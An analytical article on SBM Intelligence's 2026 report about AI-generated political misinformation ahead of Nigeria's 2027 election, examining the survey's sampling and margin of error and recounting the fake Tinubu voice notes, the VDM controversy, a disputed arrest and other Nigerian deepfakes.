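# The SBM Intelligence report on AI misinformation and Nigeria's 2027 elections

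## The report, its argument and the 2027 election

SBM Intelligence's *The Algorithm and the Ballot Box*, published in July 2026, is a report on AI and political misinformation in Nigeria, where voters choose a president on 16 January 2027. Its headline finding, based on a survey of 829 people in eight of the country's 36 states, is that 66.5% of Nigerians are "extremely or very concerned" about political misinformation made with AI. SBM found this concern among men and women, across age groups and education levels. The firm also did desk research on Nigerian law, social media platforms' policies and how political news reaches voters. SBM argues that Nigeria is badly placed to stop AI-generated falsehoods from spreading before the election and has little time left to prepare.

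SBM Intelligence, also known as SB Morgen, is a commercial research firm. TechCabal's *Nigeria heads into 2027 election worried about AI, report warns it’s unprepared*, a detailed press account of the report, describes the firm's business as market and security intelligence. Clients pay it for research, forecasts and advice about risk. *SBM Intelligence*, the firm's entry on ReliefWeb, a UN-run information site for aid workers, lists its clients as technology startups, consumer-goods companies, media, investors, insurers, multilateral organisations and governments across Africa. The firm's lead partner, Cheta Nwanze, has a background in security and IT risk advice, according to *Cheta Nwanze*, a profile by the think tank APRI.

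Balogun (2026) reported in *The business opportunity emerging from AI election misinformation in Nigeria* that SBM also sees a possible new market for Nigerian technology firms in countering misinformation made with AI. SBM advises startups and investors, so it has some interest in such a market existing. Plenty of sound research comes from firms with something to sell, so this is no reason to dismiss the findings.

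### The basic terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. An AI-generated fake is material that someone makes or alters with AI and passes off as genuine. A deepfake is an AI-generated fake that depicts, in images or sound, a real person saying or doing something they did not. For example, a recording of the president's cloned voice saying words he never spoke is a deepfake, but an AI picture that exaggerates the crowd at a rally is only an AI-generated fake.

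Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it knows that. Disinformation is false content spread in order to deceive. *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria’s 2027 elections*, by the fact-checking organisation DUBAWA, describes how a viewer named Enoche sent a suspicious video to an acquaintance for checking. By the time it was found to be a deepfake, it had already spread from WhatsApp to Telegram. The video's maker was spreading disinformation if they meant to deceive, while people who forwarded it in good faith were spreading misinformation.

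### The election

The Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) runs Nigeria's federal and state elections, registers voters and parties, and draws constituency boundaries. INEC's *Report of the 2023 General Election* (2024) records 93.5 million registered voters and 176,846 polling units. INEC groups the 36 states and the Federal Capital Territory around Abuja into six geopolitical zones, and SBM drew respondents from all six. SBM's most striking regional claim concerns the South East, the zone with the fewest registered voters.

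| Geopolitical zone | States | Registered voters, 2023 | Share of register |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Central | Benue, Kogi, Kwara, Nasarawa, Niger, Plateau, and the Federal Capital Territory | 15.4 million | 16.4% |
| North East | Adamawa, Bauchi, Borno, Gombe, Taraba, Yobe | 12.5 million | 13.4% |
| North West | Jigawa, Kaduna, Kano, Katsina, Kebbi, Sokoto, Zamfara | 22.3 million | 23.8% |
| South East | Abia, Anambra, Ebonyi, Enugu, Imo | 10.9 million | 11.7% |
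| South South | Akwa Ibom, Bayelsa, Cross River, Delta, Edo, Rivers | 14.4 million | 15.4% |
| South West | Ekiti, Lagos, Ogun, Ondo, Osun, Oyo | 18.0 million | 19.2% |

INEC cleared presidential candidates from 18 of Nigeria's 22 registered parties (Dunamis and Abdulrasheed, 2026, *PROFILES*). Analysts expect a three-way contest (Adetayo, 2026, *Fractured opposition battles Nigeria's Tinubu as presidential campaigns begin*). President Bola Tinubu of the All Progressives Congress is seeking a second term. Atiku Abubakar, a former vice president who has run many times, is the African Democratic Congress candidate. Peter Obi, a former state governor with a large following among young people, is the Nigeria Democratic Congress candidate.

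All three ran in 2023, when Tinubu won with 36.6% of the vote, against 29% for Atiku and 25% for Obi, according to allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026). His two main rivals together took more than half the vote, yet efforts to build a joint opposition coalition for 2027 failed.

Voters will choose the president and the National Assembly on 16 January 2027, and state governors and state assemblies on 6 February. Nigerian elections are often postponed. According to INEC, the 2023 presidential election was the first since 2007 to take place on its original date. In 2015 the commission postponed the vote by six weeks because of insecurity in the north, and in 2023 it still delayed the state elections by a week because of litigation over the machines that check voters' identity.

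INEC has refused to move the election dates this time, as ThisDay's *INEC Forecloses Changing 2027 Election Timetable, Says Polls Can’t Be Shifted* (2026) reported on 1 November. On 12 November the INEC chairman, Joash Amupitan, said the commission was still waiting for part of its election budget, but he had been assured that the money would arrive by the end of the month. On 2 December he told civil society groups that INEC was ready. It had bought 57,000 identity-checking devices and finished a six-day stress test, according to Premium Times' *INEC ready to deliver credible elections in 2027* (2026), a press release that gives the commission's own account. As of 6 December 2026, the timetable has not changed.

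### Why trust in results was already low

Many Nigerians had stopped trusting official results before AI was a factor, and much of that distrust dates from the presidential election of 25 February 2023. In Nigeria, officials count the ballots at each polling unit and announce the result on the spot. The figures then go to collation centres to be added up. INEC had built a website, the INEC Result Viewing portal (IReV), so that anyone could see the results from each polling unit and compare them with the totals announced at the collation centres.

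On election day, polling officials uploaded the National Assembly results, but the server returned an error when they tried to upload the presidential results. INEC took a year to give a comprehensive explanation, in which it blamed a configuration bug, as TheCable's *‘HTTP server error’* reported. Of the 470 contests the commission had set up in the system, only the presidential one failed. The total matches one presidential race, 109 Senate seats and 360 seats in the House of Representatives.

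INEC maintains that the glitch did not affect the credibility of the election. It argues, as quoted by Channels Television, that agents of the parties and security services had already received copies of the results at the polling stations. This is a reasonable argument that the parties would have noticed a false total, but it is less reassuring to ordinary voters, who had no copies and had expected to check the portal. International observers from the US-based National Democratic Institute (NDI) wrote that INEC's "lack of transparency about the cause and extent" of the day's problems had considerably shaken voters' trust.

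INEC no longer disputes the damage to its reputation. Amupitan said in London on 12 November that the 2023 elections had left "a significant trust deficit" from which the commission had not fully recovered, according to INEC's account of the event, *WHY NIGERIANS SHOULD TRUST THE COMMISSION*. He added that an audit had traced the worst failures to the collation centres, and that some of the polling-unit results on IReV in 2023 had been inaccurate. INEC has since added a check meant to keep inaccurate results off the portal.

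The distrust goes beyond one website. In International IDEA's *Democracy under pressure*, Samson Itodo writes that many Nigerians think their vote makes no difference and that the outcome is decided in advance. He attributes this partly to conflicting results from the same polling unit. At a meeting with INEC in March 2026, the head of the parties' joint advisory council called for a law requiring results to be transmitted electronically, TheNigeriaLawyer reported. People who distrust elections in this way are probably less likely to believe INEC when it says that a recording is fake or a result is real.

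### SBM's argument

SBM's case follows a fake from the person who makes it to the voter who believes it.

SBM argues that AI fakes are now easy to make. Its chief example is an AI voice note of Tinubu from May 2026, which it calls "a warning shot". Tools that produce convincing content in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin English are widely available, and people without technical skill can increasingly use them. Much of Nigeria's political conflict takes place in these languages, but according to SBM, fact-checkers work mainly in English and INEC monitors online content almost entirely in English. A fake in Hausa could therefore circulate for some time before anyone able to correct it noticed.

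Fakes then reach voters through social media, which 52.1% of the people in SBM's survey named as their main source of political news. WhatsApp is the dominant platform, used by an estimated 95.1% of Nigerian internet users, according to a figure relayed by TechCabal. Its end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipients read a message, so the company cannot see, label or remove a fake in a private chat. Public platforms such as Facebook, X and TikTok can label and remove fakes, but SBM considers the moderation of AI content "either absent or ineffective" on most platforms, especially in African markets.

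The recipient might still stop the fake by checking it. Most people surveyed said they check political claims in some way, with 53.3% comparing them with other news sources and 20.9% searching online. About 12% said they do not verify political information before accepting or sharing it. SBM worries that even this minority could mean millions of voters passing fakes along. Twelve percent of the 2023 voter register would be about 11 million people.

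In the South East, the non-verification rate was 42.7%, and 82.5% of respondents relied on social media as their main source. Yet only 38.9% were extremely or very concerned about AI-generated misinformation, the lowest figure of any zone. SBM calls this the "Southeast Paradox" and treats the zone as the country's most urgent weak point.

SBM does not expect the state to step in effectively. The Cybercrimes Act predates deepfakes, according to SBM, and a pending bill to create an AI commission contains no enforcement provisions. INEC held a workshop on regulation in March 2026, which SBM describes as "a start, not a system". The AI unit that INEC set up in May 2025 had launched no major programme by the time of the report.

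The four steps depend on one another. Cheap fakes would do little harm if platforms caught them early, and an encrypted app would be less of a worry if nearly everyone who used it checked what they received. Careless users would matter less if a regulator could have a fake removed within hours. SBM claims that all of these safeguards are weak at once, leaving the way from an AI tool to a mass audience "essentially unobstructed". The 66.5% figure measures worry and is separate from the four steps. SBM sets it beside the figures on behaviour to argue that worried people are not always careful.

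SBM is more cautious about how fakes affect their audience. It accepts that researchers have found little evidence that AI-generated content by itself changes how people vote. It emphasises the harm to trust, including trust in genuine evidence. Once people know that a convincing recording can be fake, a politician caught out by a real one can claim that it is AI. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

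The report ends with a call for "organised, resourced, time-bound action before January 2027". SBM thinks Nigeria already has the institutional knowledge and civic groups for this but lacks organisation and money. It wants regulators and technology companies to agree on how to identify and handle AI-generated political content before campaigning intensifies. It also wants fact-checking groups such as DUBAWA and the Nigeria Fact-Checkers' Coalition to expand across the regions and build AI detection into their routine work. The timing was tight from the start, as presidential campaigning opened on 19 August, only weeks after the report came out. By 6 December, the presidential vote was less than six weeks away.

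## What the survey asked and what 66.5% can show

The 66.5% figure comes from about 551 of SBM Intelligence's 829 respondents, and SBM presents it as the view of Nigerians in general. SBM doesn't explain in its public summary of the report how it chose the respondents or exactly what it asked them, so readers can't tell from the summary whether that is fair.

Most of the available detail comes from a sister report, SBM Intelligence's *The SBM Voter Sentiment Tracker* (2026), which was released in June. It covers how Nigerians might vote and also draws on 829 respondents in all six zones. According to Nairametrics' *Southwest likely to decide winner of 2027 presidential election* (2026), SBM's questions for the tracker also covered media habits and concern about AI-generated misinformation. SBM does not state in either summary that the two reports share a survey, but they almost certainly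 do, because two separate surveys in the same spring are unlikely to have had exactly 829 respondents each.

### How SBM found its respondents

Nairametrics reported that interviewers spoke to eligible voters face to face in markets, schools, hotels and viewing centres (halls where people pay to watch football on television). Effiong, SBM's managing partner, said the data came from the firm's long-running "Jollof Index" series, according to Arise News' *Ikemesit Effiong*. The index tracks the prices of the twelve ingredients of jollof rice, a West African staple. SBM therefore already had people working in markets, which may explain why it interviewed voters there.

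Nothing in these accounts suggests that SBM picked people at random. In a random sample, every adult has a known chance of selection, which lets a pollster generalise from a few hundred people to a country. Interviewers at a market or a hotel can only reach the people who are there. Farmers in remote villages and people who stay home to look after children probably had little chance of taking part.

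SBM also did not weight the answers using voter registration or demographic data, according to the newspaper BusinessDay. Weighting counts some people's answers more heavily, so that a group with too few respondents still has its proper influence on the total. Without it, the national figure reflects the mix of people who were interviewed.

SBM's summaries do not give the number of respondents per zone, but it can be worked out from the percentages. In the North West, SBM reported shares of 82.4%, 74.5%, 58.8% and 18.6% on various questions, which match 84, 76, 60 and 19 people out of 102. The same method works for the other zones, and the respondent counts for all the zones add up to exactly 829. These counts also reproduce the tracker's national voting figure of 57.4% for Peter Obi's party, the Nigeria Democratic Congress (NDC).

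| Geopolitical zone | Respondents (worked out) | Share of sample | Share of 2023 register |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Central | 101 | 12.2% | 16.4% |
| North East | 104 | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| North West | 102 | 12.3% | 23.8% |
| South East | 103 | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| South South | 210 | 25.3% | 15.4% |
| South West | 209 | 25.2% | 19.2% |

The North West has almost a quarter of Nigeria's registered voters but supplied only an eighth of the sample, while the South South is heavily over-represented. Weighting the zones by their share of registered voters would move the NDC's 57.4% by only about half a point. The effect on the AI figure is harder to work out because SBM's summary gives the level of concern for only one zone, the South East.

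A more serious problem is that so few places represent each zone. Judging by the numbers, SBM seems to have done about 100 interviews in each of eight places, with two in the South South, two in the South West and one in every other zone. Press accounts of the tracker mention eight states and the Federal Capital Territory, which would make nine. SBM's summaries do not name the states. Its separate quality-of-life survey used Abuja, Anambra, Bauchi, Cross River, Kano, Lagos, Oyo and at least one other place, according to Premium Times' *Nearly 9 in 10 Cross River residents consider leaving state*. That list would fit the pattern here.

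If SBM used the same places again, respondents in Kano represented all seven states of the North West. Obi's ally Rabiu Kwankwaso was governor of Kano, as News Times' *Hardship, Insecurity Threaten Tinubu’s Re-Election* (2026) mentions. That could help explain why 58.8% of the North West sample backed the NDC. How local loyalties would affect answers about AI is less obvious, but people in one city tend to hear the same news and share the same worries.

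### The margin of error

A margin of error is the range around a survey figure that allows for chance in who took part. At 95% confidence, the formula for a simple random sample is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. For SBM's headline figure of 66.5%, this is 1.96 × √(0.665 × 0.335 / 829), or about 3.2 percentage points. If SBM had drawn 829 adults at random from the whole country, the true figure would probably lie between about 63% and 70%.

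The formula treats each respondent as a separate draw from the whole population. SBM's respondents came in clusters, and a hundred people from one city provide less information about Nigeria than a hundred people spread across the country. The design effect measures this loss as the ratio of an estimate's variance to the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. The margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 2 would raise SBM's margin to about 4.5 points.

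A design effect of 2 is probably low for a survey like this. For clusters of equal size, the design effect is roughly 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people per cluster and ρ measures how alike their answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). With about 104 people in each place, a ρ of just 0.01 gives a design effect of 2. A ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of about 6 and a margin of error of 8 points.

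Another Nigerian poll gives a more concrete basis for estimating SBM's margin of error. Yiaga Africa, a civic group that monitors elections, interviewed 1,500 people by telephone in all 36 states and the capital territory in December 2025 and gave a margin of 4.26 points, according to Legit.ng's *Yiaga Africa Speaks Ahead of 2027 Polls*. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.5 points, so Yiaga's figure implies a design effect of about 2.8. The same design effect would give SBM's survey a margin of about 5.4 points, or a range of 61% to 72%.

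Even at the low end of these ranges, a clear majority is concerned. But the ranges account only for chance, and they assume random selection at some stage. If people in the markets and hotels where SBM conducted interviews worry more or less about AI than other Nigerians, interviewing ten times as many of them would narrow the ranges without correcting for that difference.

Suppose, for illustration, that the sort of people SBM reached make up 60% of adults, and that only 30% of other adults are very concerned about AI-generated misinformation. The national figure would then be about 52%, which is still a majority but far below the share implied by "two-thirds of Nigerians".

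SBM has run a much larger survey before. For the 2023 election, it polled 11,534 people across every state in a survey commissioned by the civic group Enough is Enough Nigeria, according to Nairametrics' *Nigerians will need a second round to decide the next president* (2023). The survey was designed to reflect the population by age, gender, religion, income and place of residence, but 62% of respondents were men. It found no clear front-runner, which fits the close result, although the election did not go to the second round that the headline predicted.

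### How the sample compares with other polls

One way to look for bias is to compare SBM's political findings with those of other pollsters. In SBM's sample, 79.8% said Nigeria was moving in the wrong direction, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Eight in 10 Nigerians dissatisfied, decry insecurity, governance issues*. President Tinubu's net favourability (the share viewing him favourably minus the share viewing him unfavourably) was −58.5.

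NOIPolls, a Nigerian polling company, found less public discontent than SBM did. Its *Approval rating rises first time in 2026* (2026) reported that 36% approved of the government's performance in May and June. Even if everyone else disapproved, the net score would be only −28. On 30 September, NOIPolls reported that 57% thought the country was moving in the wrong direction, almost 23 points below SBM's figure in May.

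These comparisons suggest, but don't prove, that SBM's respondents were unusually discontented. Approving of a government's performance is different from liking a president, and opinion may have improved between May and September. NOIPolls' approval figure is also not very steady, since it rose 18 points in one month, from 36% in June to 54% in July. Another pollster, Harmattan Intelligence, found even more discontent than SBM. *New National Poll Highlights Cost Of Living Crisis, Governance Concerns* (Uma, 2026) reported that 75% of the 1,000 registered voters Harmattan polled by telephone strongly disapproved of Tinubu's performance.

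NOIPolls and Harmattan did more than SBM seems to have done to reach a cross-section of the country. NOIPolls draws respondents at random from a database of more than 70 million phone owners, proportionately across groups such as age, gender and state, and interviews them in English, Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba. Harmattan offered the same five languages. NOIPolls also carried out the Nigerian fieldwork for Afrobarometer, a pan-African survey network, in June and July 2024. That survey used a random sample of 1,600 adults and had a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, according to Afrobarometer's *Nigeria Round 10 summary of results*. Putting SBM's question to a sample of this kind would be the best test of the 66.5%.

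Discontent matters here because it may be linked to worry about AI. Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed two surveys, of 1,003 and 1,059 American adults, carried out during and after the 2024 presidential election. In both, people who thought they had often seen AI-made campaign material had less confidence in the election. The surveys cannot show which came first. Seeing suspected fakes may reduce confidence, or people who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect a fake.

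The second explanation is plausible for Nigeria, where only 45% of Yiaga's respondents trusted INEC to deliver a credible election. Some of the concern SBM measured may be ordinary distrust of politics, which respondents expressed as worry about AI because an interviewer brought it up. SBM could check this, since it asked the same people about their confidence in the electoral process. If those with the least confidence were also the most worried about AI, the 66.5% would partly reflect the trust INEC lost in 2023.

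### What the question leaves open

SBM's summary does not include the wording of the question or the full list of answers. "Extremely or very concerned" presumably combines the top two answers on a scale, but how to interpret 66.5% depends on the other options. If people could also choose "somewhat", "slightly" or "not at all", 66.5% is a strong result. If the only other option was "not concerned", many people with mild worries may have chosen "very concerned". SBM also does not separate the extremely concerned from the very concerned, or report how many people had no opinion.

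It is also unclear whether interviewers explained what AI-generated misinformation is. Some people in a market will never have knowingly seen a deepfake, and an interviewer who describes one and then asks whether it is worrying may create the concern. The order of the questions could have a similar effect. SBM's questionnaire also covered national problems and confidence in the electoral process, and respondents who had just discussed those problems may have been in a gloomy mood when asked about AI.

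The 66.5% figure also does not show how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. When SBM asked about Nigeria's most pressing problems, 45% put insecurity and terrorism first. The question about AI fakes did not ask respondents to weigh them against other problems, and a voter can be very concerned about many things at once.

### Concern, expectation and likelihood

News coverage tends to conflate three claims: that Nigerians are concerned about AI-generated misinformation, that they expect it to disrupt the election, and that it probably will. SBM's figure supports only the first. People can worry a lot about something they think is unlikely, as many nervous flyers do. Others may expect many AI fakes but not be concerned, because they think the result is fixed anyway.

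TechCabal presented respondents' concern as an expectation when it wrote that most Nigerians "fear artificial intelligence will fuel political misinformation". SBM Intelligence's *Media mentions this week* records that Effiong went further in television interviews, warning that 2027 could be Nigeria's "first proper AI election". He may be right, but that forecast came from SBM, not from the respondents.

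On 12 November, NOIPolls listed an Afrobarometer finding that Nigerians doubt the fairness of the 2027 election and expect widespread abuses. That finding concerns abuses in general, so it does not show how many people expect abuses involving AI. No opinion poll can establish whether disruption is likely, because that depends on who makes fakes, how far the fakes spread and whether anyone stops them.

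### Does concern cut across age, gender and education?

SBM writes that concern "cuts across age, gender and education" and is "not an elite concern", but its summary gives no figures for these groups. The claim could mean that more than half of every group was concerned, which would still allow large gaps between groups, or that all the groups were about equally concerned.

BusinessDay reported that the tracker showed growing concern about AI-generated misinformation, "particularly among older voters", which suggests that the age groups differed. This is still compatible with a majority in every age group. The claim that concern was growing is doubtful, because this was SBM's first tracker survey and there was no earlier figure to compare it with.

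The sample is too small to rule out sizeable differences between groups. If half the respondents were women, the margin of error on the gap between women and men would be about 6 points for a simple random sample, and about 9 with a design effect of 2. The margin would be wider still for smaller groups, such as people over 60 or those with no schooling. Differences by education are especially hard to judge because the survey used venues such as schools and hotels, which probably attract people who are better educated or better off than average. Concern was not shared across all regions, as it was below 40% in the South East.

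### When SBM asked

SBM probably finished its interviews before its own best example of a political deepfake, a fake recording of Tinubu, came out. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the recording to 27 May. Nairametrics and The Guardian Nigeria place the interviews in the third week of May. TechCabal gives a looser period of April to May, so a few interviews may have taken place later, and the recording may have circulated a little before the OECD logged it.

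If the narrower dates are right, the 66.5% cannot be a reaction to the recording and the row that followed. This helps SBM's case in one respect, because people were already worried without a famous example fresh in their minds. It also means the figure is old, since SBM collected it before the parties began campaigning in August and nearly eight months before the presidential vote. Concern may have risen since, or people may have grown used to fakes. Effiong said SBM would keep running periodic surveys before the election. Repeating the same question in the same places would at least show the direction of change, even if the sample stayed unrepresentative.

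### SBM's interest in the result

In *AI election integrity market opens as Nigeria races against 2027 misinformation threat*, Balogun (2026) lists technology companies, cybersecurity firms, fact-checkers and providers of digital literacy training as businesses that stand to gain from the market SBM sees in countering AI misinformation. SBM itself could gain only indirectly, because some of these businesses could become clients and a striking number brings publicity. In its roundup of the tracker's coverage on CNBC Africa and Arise News, SBM said it had "a good week" in the media.

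An interest like this is more likely to affect which results a firm puts in the headline and how it describes them than to lead it to invent answers. SBM's wording shows small signs of this. In the same roundup, SBM described its 829 eligible voters as "nearly 1,000 likely voters", which makes the sample sound larger and more politically engaged. The summary of the AI report describes people who said they were concerned as "alarmed".

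SBM has also published caveats that a firm set on selling a crisis would probably have left out. It told readers of the tracker that the findings were a snapshot of opinion, not a forecast, and its AI report is cautious about whether fakes change votes. The missing details about the method are a better reason for caution than the commercial motive. SBM could remove many of the doubts by publishing the questionnaire, the names of the eight states and the full tables of answers.

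## AI-generated fakes in Nigerian politics and who makes them

SBM starts its argument with the claim that almost anyone can now make a convincing fake, which is largely right. Nigerians have shared doctored clips of their politicians since at least the 2023 campaign, and the makers identified so far mostly appear to be amateurs, party supporters or people after a little money. The best-known case, the Tinubu recording of May 2026, was about a minute of audio, and much of the trouble it caused came from the government's response.

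### What it takes to make one

Voice-cloning software copies a person's voice from a sample and can then read any text aloud in that voice. Microsoft researchers showed in 2023 that a three-second sample could be enough, and a president's speeches provide hours of audio. Commercial services cost a few dollars a month, and free programs run on a good home computer. Video generators turn a written description into a short clip with matching speech, usually for well under a dollar per second of footage. Many political fakes are simpler, consisting of either a fake voice laid over real footage or a single fake photograph.

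Language is a bigger obstacle than price. Speech software is trained on recordings, and far more of them exist in English than in Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba. All three are tonal languages, in which pitch changes the meaning of a word. The Yoruba letters *ọkọ* can mean a husband, a hoe or a vehicle depending on the tones. People often leave out the tone marks when they type, so the software can produce the wrong tones, which a native speaker would quickly notice. Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, but a voice trained on American or British speech can still get the accent and rhythm wrong.

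These weaknesses are shrinking. Nigerian developers have released speech software for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, such as the open-source model YarnGPT. A person can also avoid the pronunciation problem by speaking the words and using software to change only the voice. In its 2025 investigation, Dubawa found AI clips of Tinubu speaking Hausa, including one in which he seemed to recommend hard drugs. Tinubu speaks limited Hausa, so a clip of him speaking it fluently should make listeners who know this suspicious.

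SBM's claim that convincing tools exist for all four languages is therefore plausible, but there seems to be no published test of how often the generated voices fool native speakers. The Tinubu voice notes were in English, so they do not provide one.

### The Tinubu voice notes

Martins Vincent Otse, a social media activist known as VeryDarkMan or VDM, posted a video on Instagram on 26 May 2026 in reply to another content creator, who had claimed that his necklace was a charm. In it he played a clip from the 2023 campaign in which Tinubu promised reliable electricity and told voters not to give him a second term if he failed. The clip was genuine, and it was awkward for Tinubu, who is now president and seeking re-election.

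Someone then copied the video, kept its opening and replaced the campaign clip with three fake WhatsApp voice notes in Tinubu's voice. The edit made VDM seem to be playing leaked recordings of the president and reacting to them. FactCheckHub, a Nigerian fact-checking group, found the original and compared the two versions, according to *Presidency goofs, falsely accuses VDM over doctored ‘Tinubu audio’* by the International Centre for Investigative Reporting (ICIR), a Nigerian newsroom.

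Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM's purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026) transcribes the voice notes. In the first, the voice says he is winning the election and does not care what is happening in the country. In the second, he says that Peter Obi refused to step down for him, that he will make sure insecurity affects the South East more, and that he will keep borrowing from the World Bank. Obi comes from the South East, where many people already feel that the federal government neglects them, so this note was well chosen to cause anger. In the third, he says he does not want to end the insecurity because his party needs it to raise election funds.

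A TikTok account called RATEL TV posted the doctored video with a caption inviting people to hear a leaked voice note. A second TikTok account posted it too, and copies appeared on Facebook, X and WhatsApp, where someone sent one to Dubawa to check. By 29 May the RATEL TV post had only 211 likes, 32 comments and 25 shares. One commenter asked where the video came from, and another complained that the page kept adding AI material to VDM's videos.

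Those numbers are tiny for a clip that, according to BusinessDay, many social media users at first believed and that set off a row lasting more than a week. Either copies elsewhere drew a much larger audience or most people heard about the recording because of the row. It is hard to say which because there is no count across all platforms.

The clip reached more people on X partly through the user @Pious_minister, who shared it as an example of "cheap propaganda" but assumed that VDM had really played the audio. Bayo Onanuga, Tinubu's special adviser on information, then wrote that VDM "needs to face the weight of the law" for spreading it. Onanuga had recognised that the audio was fake, but not that the video of VDM playing it was also fake. News Times' *Presidency warns against deepfake videos amid VDM controversy* (2026) reported that the presidency later warned of a growing wave of coordinated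 disinformation against Tinubu.

VDM replied on 27 May, Children's Day in Nigeria. He asked why the presidency had reacted so quickly to a fake recording when, he said, it had been silent about the abduction of teachers and pupils in Oyo State. His lawyers said that checking his verified accounts would have shown that he had neither made nor shared the audio. VDM also claimed that people were being paid to spread the story so that the authorities could arrest him for treason. He offered no proof, but he had reason to worry because the president's office had publicly called for his prosecution.

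The false accusation still appears in at least one place despite the correction. The OECD entry on the case, which AI software wrote, names VDM as the person who circulated the audio.

### How sure is it that the voice was fake?

The original Instagram video proves that VDM did not play the voice notes. Someone could still, in principle, have pasted genuine leaked recordings into the video, so Dubawa had to examine the audio itself to determine whether the voice was synthetic.

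Its fact-checkers noticed that the voice spoke fast and smoothly, without the small pauses for breath in Tinubu's real speeches. In the second note, a sentence about Obi broke off in the middle of a word, and then the tone and pitch changed. The fact-checkers then ran the notes and two genuine speeches through the Hiya Deepfake Detector, which rates how authentic a voice sounds on a scale from 0 to 100.

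| Recording | Authenticity score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| First voice note (23 seconds) | 45 |
| Second voice note (25 seconds) | 2 |
| Third voice note (20 seconds) | 48 |
| Tinubu's Eid address, from Channels TV | 97 |
| Tinubu's speech at his party's primaries, from TVC | 77 |

Only the second note's score, 2, clearly indicates a fake. The other two scored 45 and 48, which are best read as inconclusive because they are close to the middle of the scale, though nearer to a genuine speech's 77 than to 2. If those two notes had circulated without the second, the detector would have given a fact-checker very little evidence that they were fake. One person probably made all three notes with the same software, in which case the gap between 2 and 48 also shows how erratic such scores can be.

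The comparison with genuine speeches is useful but not quite fair. The two speeches were broadcast recordings, while the voice notes came from the background of a social media video that people had copied and compressed, and poor sound can affect a score. VDM's original video would have been a better comparison because the same man plays a real recording of Tinubu in the same setting. A high score for that clip would have made the scores of 45 and 48 look much more suspicious.

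A second tool rated the audio as 25% authentic and labelled it a "potential deepfake", partly because it had little or no background noise. Dubawa concluded that detection tools "confirm the audio is inauthentic", which overstates the results for two of the three notes. Dubawa's conclusion is still almost certainly right, because a president is very unlikely to record himself explaining that his party profits from insecurity, and the broken sentence sounds like an editing mistake.

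### The arrest

On 4 June Onanuga announced that police had arrested Ifechukwu Dennis in Benin City, in southern Nigeria. ICIR's *Police arrest suspect behind fake Tinubu AI audio, says Presidency* quotes Onanuga as saying that Dennis "originated the fake voice". In the same statement, Onanuga announced the arrest of another man over an "alarming post" about security in Abuja and said it showed that "reckless users of the social media won't go scot free".

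Foreign media also reported the arrest, including TRT Afrika, the Turkish state broadcaster's African service, in *Nigeria arrests man over deepfake audio of President Tinubu* (2026). Investigators seem to have been less certain than Onanuga. Rubyjeana, in *Police Arrest Suspect Over Alleged AI Voice Note Impersonating Tinubu*, cited sources who alleged that Dennis had "created or distributed" the recording and said that a technology expert had helped trace it. BusinessDay noted that the authorities had not named any charges or explained how they found him.

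The case against Dennis weakened almost immediately. VDM said the police had the wrong man, and by 5 June BusinessDay had reported his parents as saying he had only shared the clip. Before the arrest, Femi Folorunsho, a content creator known as Femi Unfiltered, had published findings that linked the video to RATEL TV and that account to Dennis. But according to TheNigeriaLawyer (2026), he later said Dennis had downloaded the clip from a larger, anonymous page impersonating VDM. That page seemed to use AI content to attract viewers and send them to a platform called Card Cosmic through an affiliate code, which typically earns its owner a fee for each new customer.

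Folorunsho had an obvious reason to distance himself from an arrest that his video may have caused, and his claim about the larger page remains unproven. The complaint that RATEL TV regularly added AI material to VDM's videos counts somewhat against Dennis, although viewers could hardly distinguish a page that did this from one that reposted another page's fakes. The second TikTok account, which had posted only videos of VDM but did not belong to him, fits Folorunsho's story that several impersonators were exploiting VDM's fame.

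Folorunsho said he had engaged lawyers to visit security facilities in Abuja and seek Dennis's release. Six months later, there seems to be no public record of a charge, a trial or a release. If Folorunsho is right, the police arrested someone who was merely easier to trace, and nobody has identified the person who made Nigeria's most famous deepfake.

The episode showed the risk of hasty accusations by officials as well as the risk of AI fakes, since the presidency accused one innocent man and may then have accused another.

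### Other fakes and how far they spread

The recording most often mentioned from the 2023 election may not have involved AI. Hours before the presidential vote, an audio clip came out in which Atiku Abubakar seemed to discuss plans to rig it. Dubawa's 2025 investigation calls the clip a deepfake, but also says fact-checkers and forensic analysts found that someone had pieced it together from his earlier speeches. They noticed mismatched voices, unnatural pauses and changes in the background sound. Ordinary audio software is enough for that kind of editing. Dubawa says the clip went viral but gives no figures.

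The Atiku clip shows that well-timed fakes do not depend on new technology. Earlier, in 2018, people shared pictures as supposed proof that President Muhammadu Buhari had died and a lookalike had replaced him. Fakes were already common in Nigerian politics before AI made them cheaper to produce and often more lifelike.

A clearer AI case began on 10 July 2025, when Peter Obi denied ever having met Sani Abacha, the general who ruled Nigeria from 1993 to 1998. The same day, an X account called Sarki posted a picture of the two men having tea together. Another account, THE TROJAN BEAST, then posted a video made from the picture. Dubawa and PRNigeria, a Nigerian news and public relations outlet, found that the picture was AI-generated. A similar image of Tinubu having tea with Abacha in the same setting had also been going around. By 18 July, the Obi picture had about 134,000 views and 1,500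 likes. At least one user took it as proof that Obi was a liar, while some of Obi's supporters blamed Atiku's camp.

Other fakes exploit fear about security. The video that Enoche saw in 2025, a mock news broadcast about soldiers guarding cattle in Yelwata, appeared within days of an attack there that killed more than 100 people. It suggested that the army cared more about cows than villagers, in a region with a long conflict between farmers and herders. In June 2026 a deepfake showed the Chief of Defence Staff and the Chief of Army Staff. Defence Headquarters said the video was digitally manipulated and told people to ignore it, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Nigerian Military Leadership*. The entry gives no figures for the video's reach and classes it as a "hazard", meaning that it could have caused harm but had not yet done so. The evidence that the video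 is fake comes largely from the military, which is a reasonable source on what its own commanders said but not an independent one.

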